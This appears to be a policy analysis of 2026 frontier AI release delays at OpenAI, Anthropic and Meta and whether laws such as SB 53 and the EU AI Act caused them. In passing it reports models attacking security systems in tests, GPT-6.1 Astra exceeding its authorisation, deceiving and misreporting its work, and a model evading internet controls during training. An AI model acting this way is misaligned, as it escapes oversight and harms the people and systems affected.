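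OpenAI wrote its rule for Critical models long before it tested Astra, so it did not invent the rule to justify slowing down. But the framework did not specify the required safeguards, so it is a better explanation for why OpenAI slowed down than for why the company was ready on 3 September.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July also contributed. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its systems and improve monitoring. It held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. Astra had no part in the attack, but without it OpenAI might have moved faster under the same framework. In the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

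OpenAI used the time to test for the behaviour that had led to the break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. For Astra's release, OpenAI also added monitoring of all customer work in which the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power. However, Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

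Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first gave only a few testers access to Astra's strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These limits made Astra less convenient to use, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain them.

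Government pressure is harder to rule out. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", which suggests the company decided first. But the results of Astra's federal review are secret, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious even if nobody asked it to wait.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

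On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company had designed the model to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, with less human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

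Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps trying is also more likely to bypass a restriction that blocks it, so OpenAI had to weigh the benefit of persistence against that risk.

In her published remarks, Jain cited neither a law nor a capability threshold, but the Preparedness Framework may still have required the decision. It calls for safeguards against a misaligned model at the Critical cyber level, which GPT-6.1 Astra had probably reached if its predecessor had. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which might have been enough on its own, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports the result.

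The announcement also came at a politically awkward time, the day before OpenAI's president was due at the White House to discuss AI safety. Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another model had got around controls meant to keep it off the internet during training. Monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for more than two hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) puts the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in the context of this wider pressure on the industry. Nothing in these reports suggests that an official asked for the delay.

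Disclosure laws provide little information about a case like this, because a developer that shelves a model before release does not have to produce California's transparency report or the Code's Model Report. OpenAI published a system card for Astra, but the public has to rely mainly on statements to the press to learn why the company held back Astra's successor.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

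Amodei announced several delays on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training.

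Some reports confused these decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describe a six-week delay to pretraining, which fits the essay's change of the pretraining start from November to January. The pause on releases has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers meet a standard that Anthropic sets.

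Anthropic delayed training its next AI model to allow time to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

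The strongest evidence for the training delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed for investors on 26 October. The blogger Tech Trenches points out that the company disclosed in it that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability, so even Tech Trenches, who is sceptical, accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But outsiders never saw the original schedule. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have employee-like access at Anthropic. They might be able to confirm the dates if the company lets them publish their findings.

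Tech Trenches also doubts that the delays hurt Anthropic much. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the day the essay appeared. The release dates support the blogger's point, since Anthropic had new products to sell throughout the autumn. The share price is weaker evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and investors already knew about the training delay from the prospectus.

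In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, apart from admitting evaluators. The November decisions show that it will slow down by itself for at least a few weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The reports of his essay mention no legal duty behind the delays. He wants a law letting regulators stop models that fail safety requirements.

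### Meta's Muse and late launches in Europe

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and the delay helped his argument by suggesting that companies already wait when they need to. In August, a Muse model had hacked another company during a test that an outside firm set up incorrectly, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The hack makes a delay over security plausible, but it doesn't show that the hack was the cause.

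Companies have more often blamed the law for late product launches in the EU, though usually data protection or competition law. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU that June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that Google had not shown it an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and control. The regulator's own statements make this one of the clearest cases of a law delaying an AI product.

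In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Axios reported that Meta's main concern was whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Meta later excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models. Yet it planned to offer the technology in Britain, where data protection law was almost identical, so the regulators' approach seems to have mattered more than the text of the law.

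In June 2024, Apple announced that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from European customers, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The law requires Apple to let other companies' products work with parts of its own, which Apple said could weaken privacy and security. Europeans could use the features in American English from that October on Macs, which the relevant rules did not cover, but had to wait until the following spring on iPhones and iPads. The difference supports Apple's explanation, though Apple was also still adding European languages during those months.

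All three decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Europeans could not use Mythos 5.1 at its release in September 2026, but that was because Anthropic had limited it to American organisations.

### The cases by cause

| Probable main cause | Model or feature | What happened | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's written framework | GPT-6 Astra | Slowed from 7 August 2026; released on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Critical cyber capability | Strong for the slowdown, though the Hugging Face break-in contributed |
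| Company's judgement, beyond its voluntary policy | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to partners from April 2026 | Attackers could use its hacking ability | Strong; Anthropic wrote that its policy did not require the limit |
| Company's judgement, perhaps with its framework | GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 release shelved | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | Moderate; political and commercial reasons pointed the same way |
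| Company's judgement | New Anthropic models | Pause on general release, announced on 30 November 2026 | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Moderate; mainly Amodei's account |
| Unclear | Meta's Muse | Delayed in 2026 | Safety and security | Weak; mainly Zuckerberg's account |
| US export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Controls imposed for 18 days in June 2026 | National security | Strong; the government's letter |
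| US government request | GPT-5.6 | Limited rollout from late June 2026 | The administration asked for it | Strong; Altman's message to employees |
| EU data protection law | Google Bard | EU launch moved from June to July 2023 | Missing information on data protection | Strong; the regulator's statements |
| EU data protection law | Multimodal Llama models | Withheld from the EU in 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | Moderate; Britain had almost the same law |
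| EU competition law | Apple Intelligence | Late on European iPhones and iPads, 2024–25 | Duty to open Apple's products to rivals | Moderate; Macs got it earlier |
| SB 53, the AI Act or the Code | None publicly known | | | |

These laws may have had an effect even though the last row is empty. For example, a developer might consider publishing a model's weights but drop the idea when its lawyers say the EU would expect a new risk assessment. If it never set a release date, nobody can observe a delay. A European start-up might also train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold. Companies have little reason to publish such decisions, and regulators may not hear of them either.

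The table may also miss models that companies stopped for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI ever planned to sell the model.

### Would the companies have decided the same without the laws?

Developers restricted models before any of these laws existed. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. At the time, SB 53 was not in force, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for these models.

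The penalties also look too small to explain most of the delays. Suppose our hypothetical developer, with revenue of $2 billion a year, expects a new model to add 10%, or $200 million a year. A six-week delay would then cost it about $23 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals less than two days of that added revenue. The maximum EU fine, about $60 million, could justify the delay only if the developer thought it had more than a 38% chance of paying it. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the risk of a forced withdrawal, any of which could matter more than the fine.

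OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra even without SB 53. The company cited its Preparedness Framework, first published two years before the law. The document it wrote for SB 53 and the Code has no automatic halt and would have let it continue development while it judged the remaining risk. The break-in at Hugging Face and the model's test results explain the timing better than the Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect five days before OpenAI announced the slowdown.

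Mythos Preview is a similar case, since Anthropic restricted the model more than its voluntary policy required. But the Code may have affected how Anthropic tested it. The company had outside testers examine the model for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. Anthropic might have chosen some of these risks anyway, but it is unlikely to have chosen exactly the Code's four by chance.

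The later decisions are harder to judge. The AI Office had sent its first formal questions by the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its second set before Anthropic announced its delays. A company that expects to explain its safeguards to a regulator may hold a release longer to finish them. But both companies also had recent break-ins to answer for, which would have worried their customers and staff even without a regulator.

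Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. SB 53 had then been in force for about a month, far too little time to measure its effect on releases. The later cases add some evidence, but there is no comparison group of similar developers subject to neither law. The best evidence would be dated internal records showing what staff recommended, what the lawyers said about each law, and when executives decided.

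### Two complaints about regulation

Some critics complain that regulation keeps useful models from the public, while others complain that it has not stopped any dangerous ones. Each group can cite laws in the table to support its complaint, but they are different laws.

Complaints about delay are justified for the June export controls and for some European launches. Europeans waited almost four months longer than Americans for Bard, and Apple's European customers waited about five months for features on phones they already owned. Bard users also got better control over their data. The June suspension is harder to defend if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right.

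But none of this shows that frontier safety laws delay useful models. Developers themselves caused the longest waits for a frontier model in 2026. The 105 days between Anthropic's first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 were due to Anthropic's caution, and repealing SB 53 would probably not have shortened the wait.

Critics are right, as far as the public record shows, that the laws have stopped no releases. This criticism applies more to the AI Act than to SB 53, which gives officials no power to block a model, though by December the Commission had held that power for only four months. Counting blocked releases also misses a law's effect on the models that do come out. A developer that fixes a weak filter because it has to describe the filter to the AI Office may still launch on schedule, with a safer model.

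A better test of these laws would be a case in which a company wanted to release a model and waited only because the law required it, but no such case is public. The closest is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI rejected the complaint and kept the model on sale.
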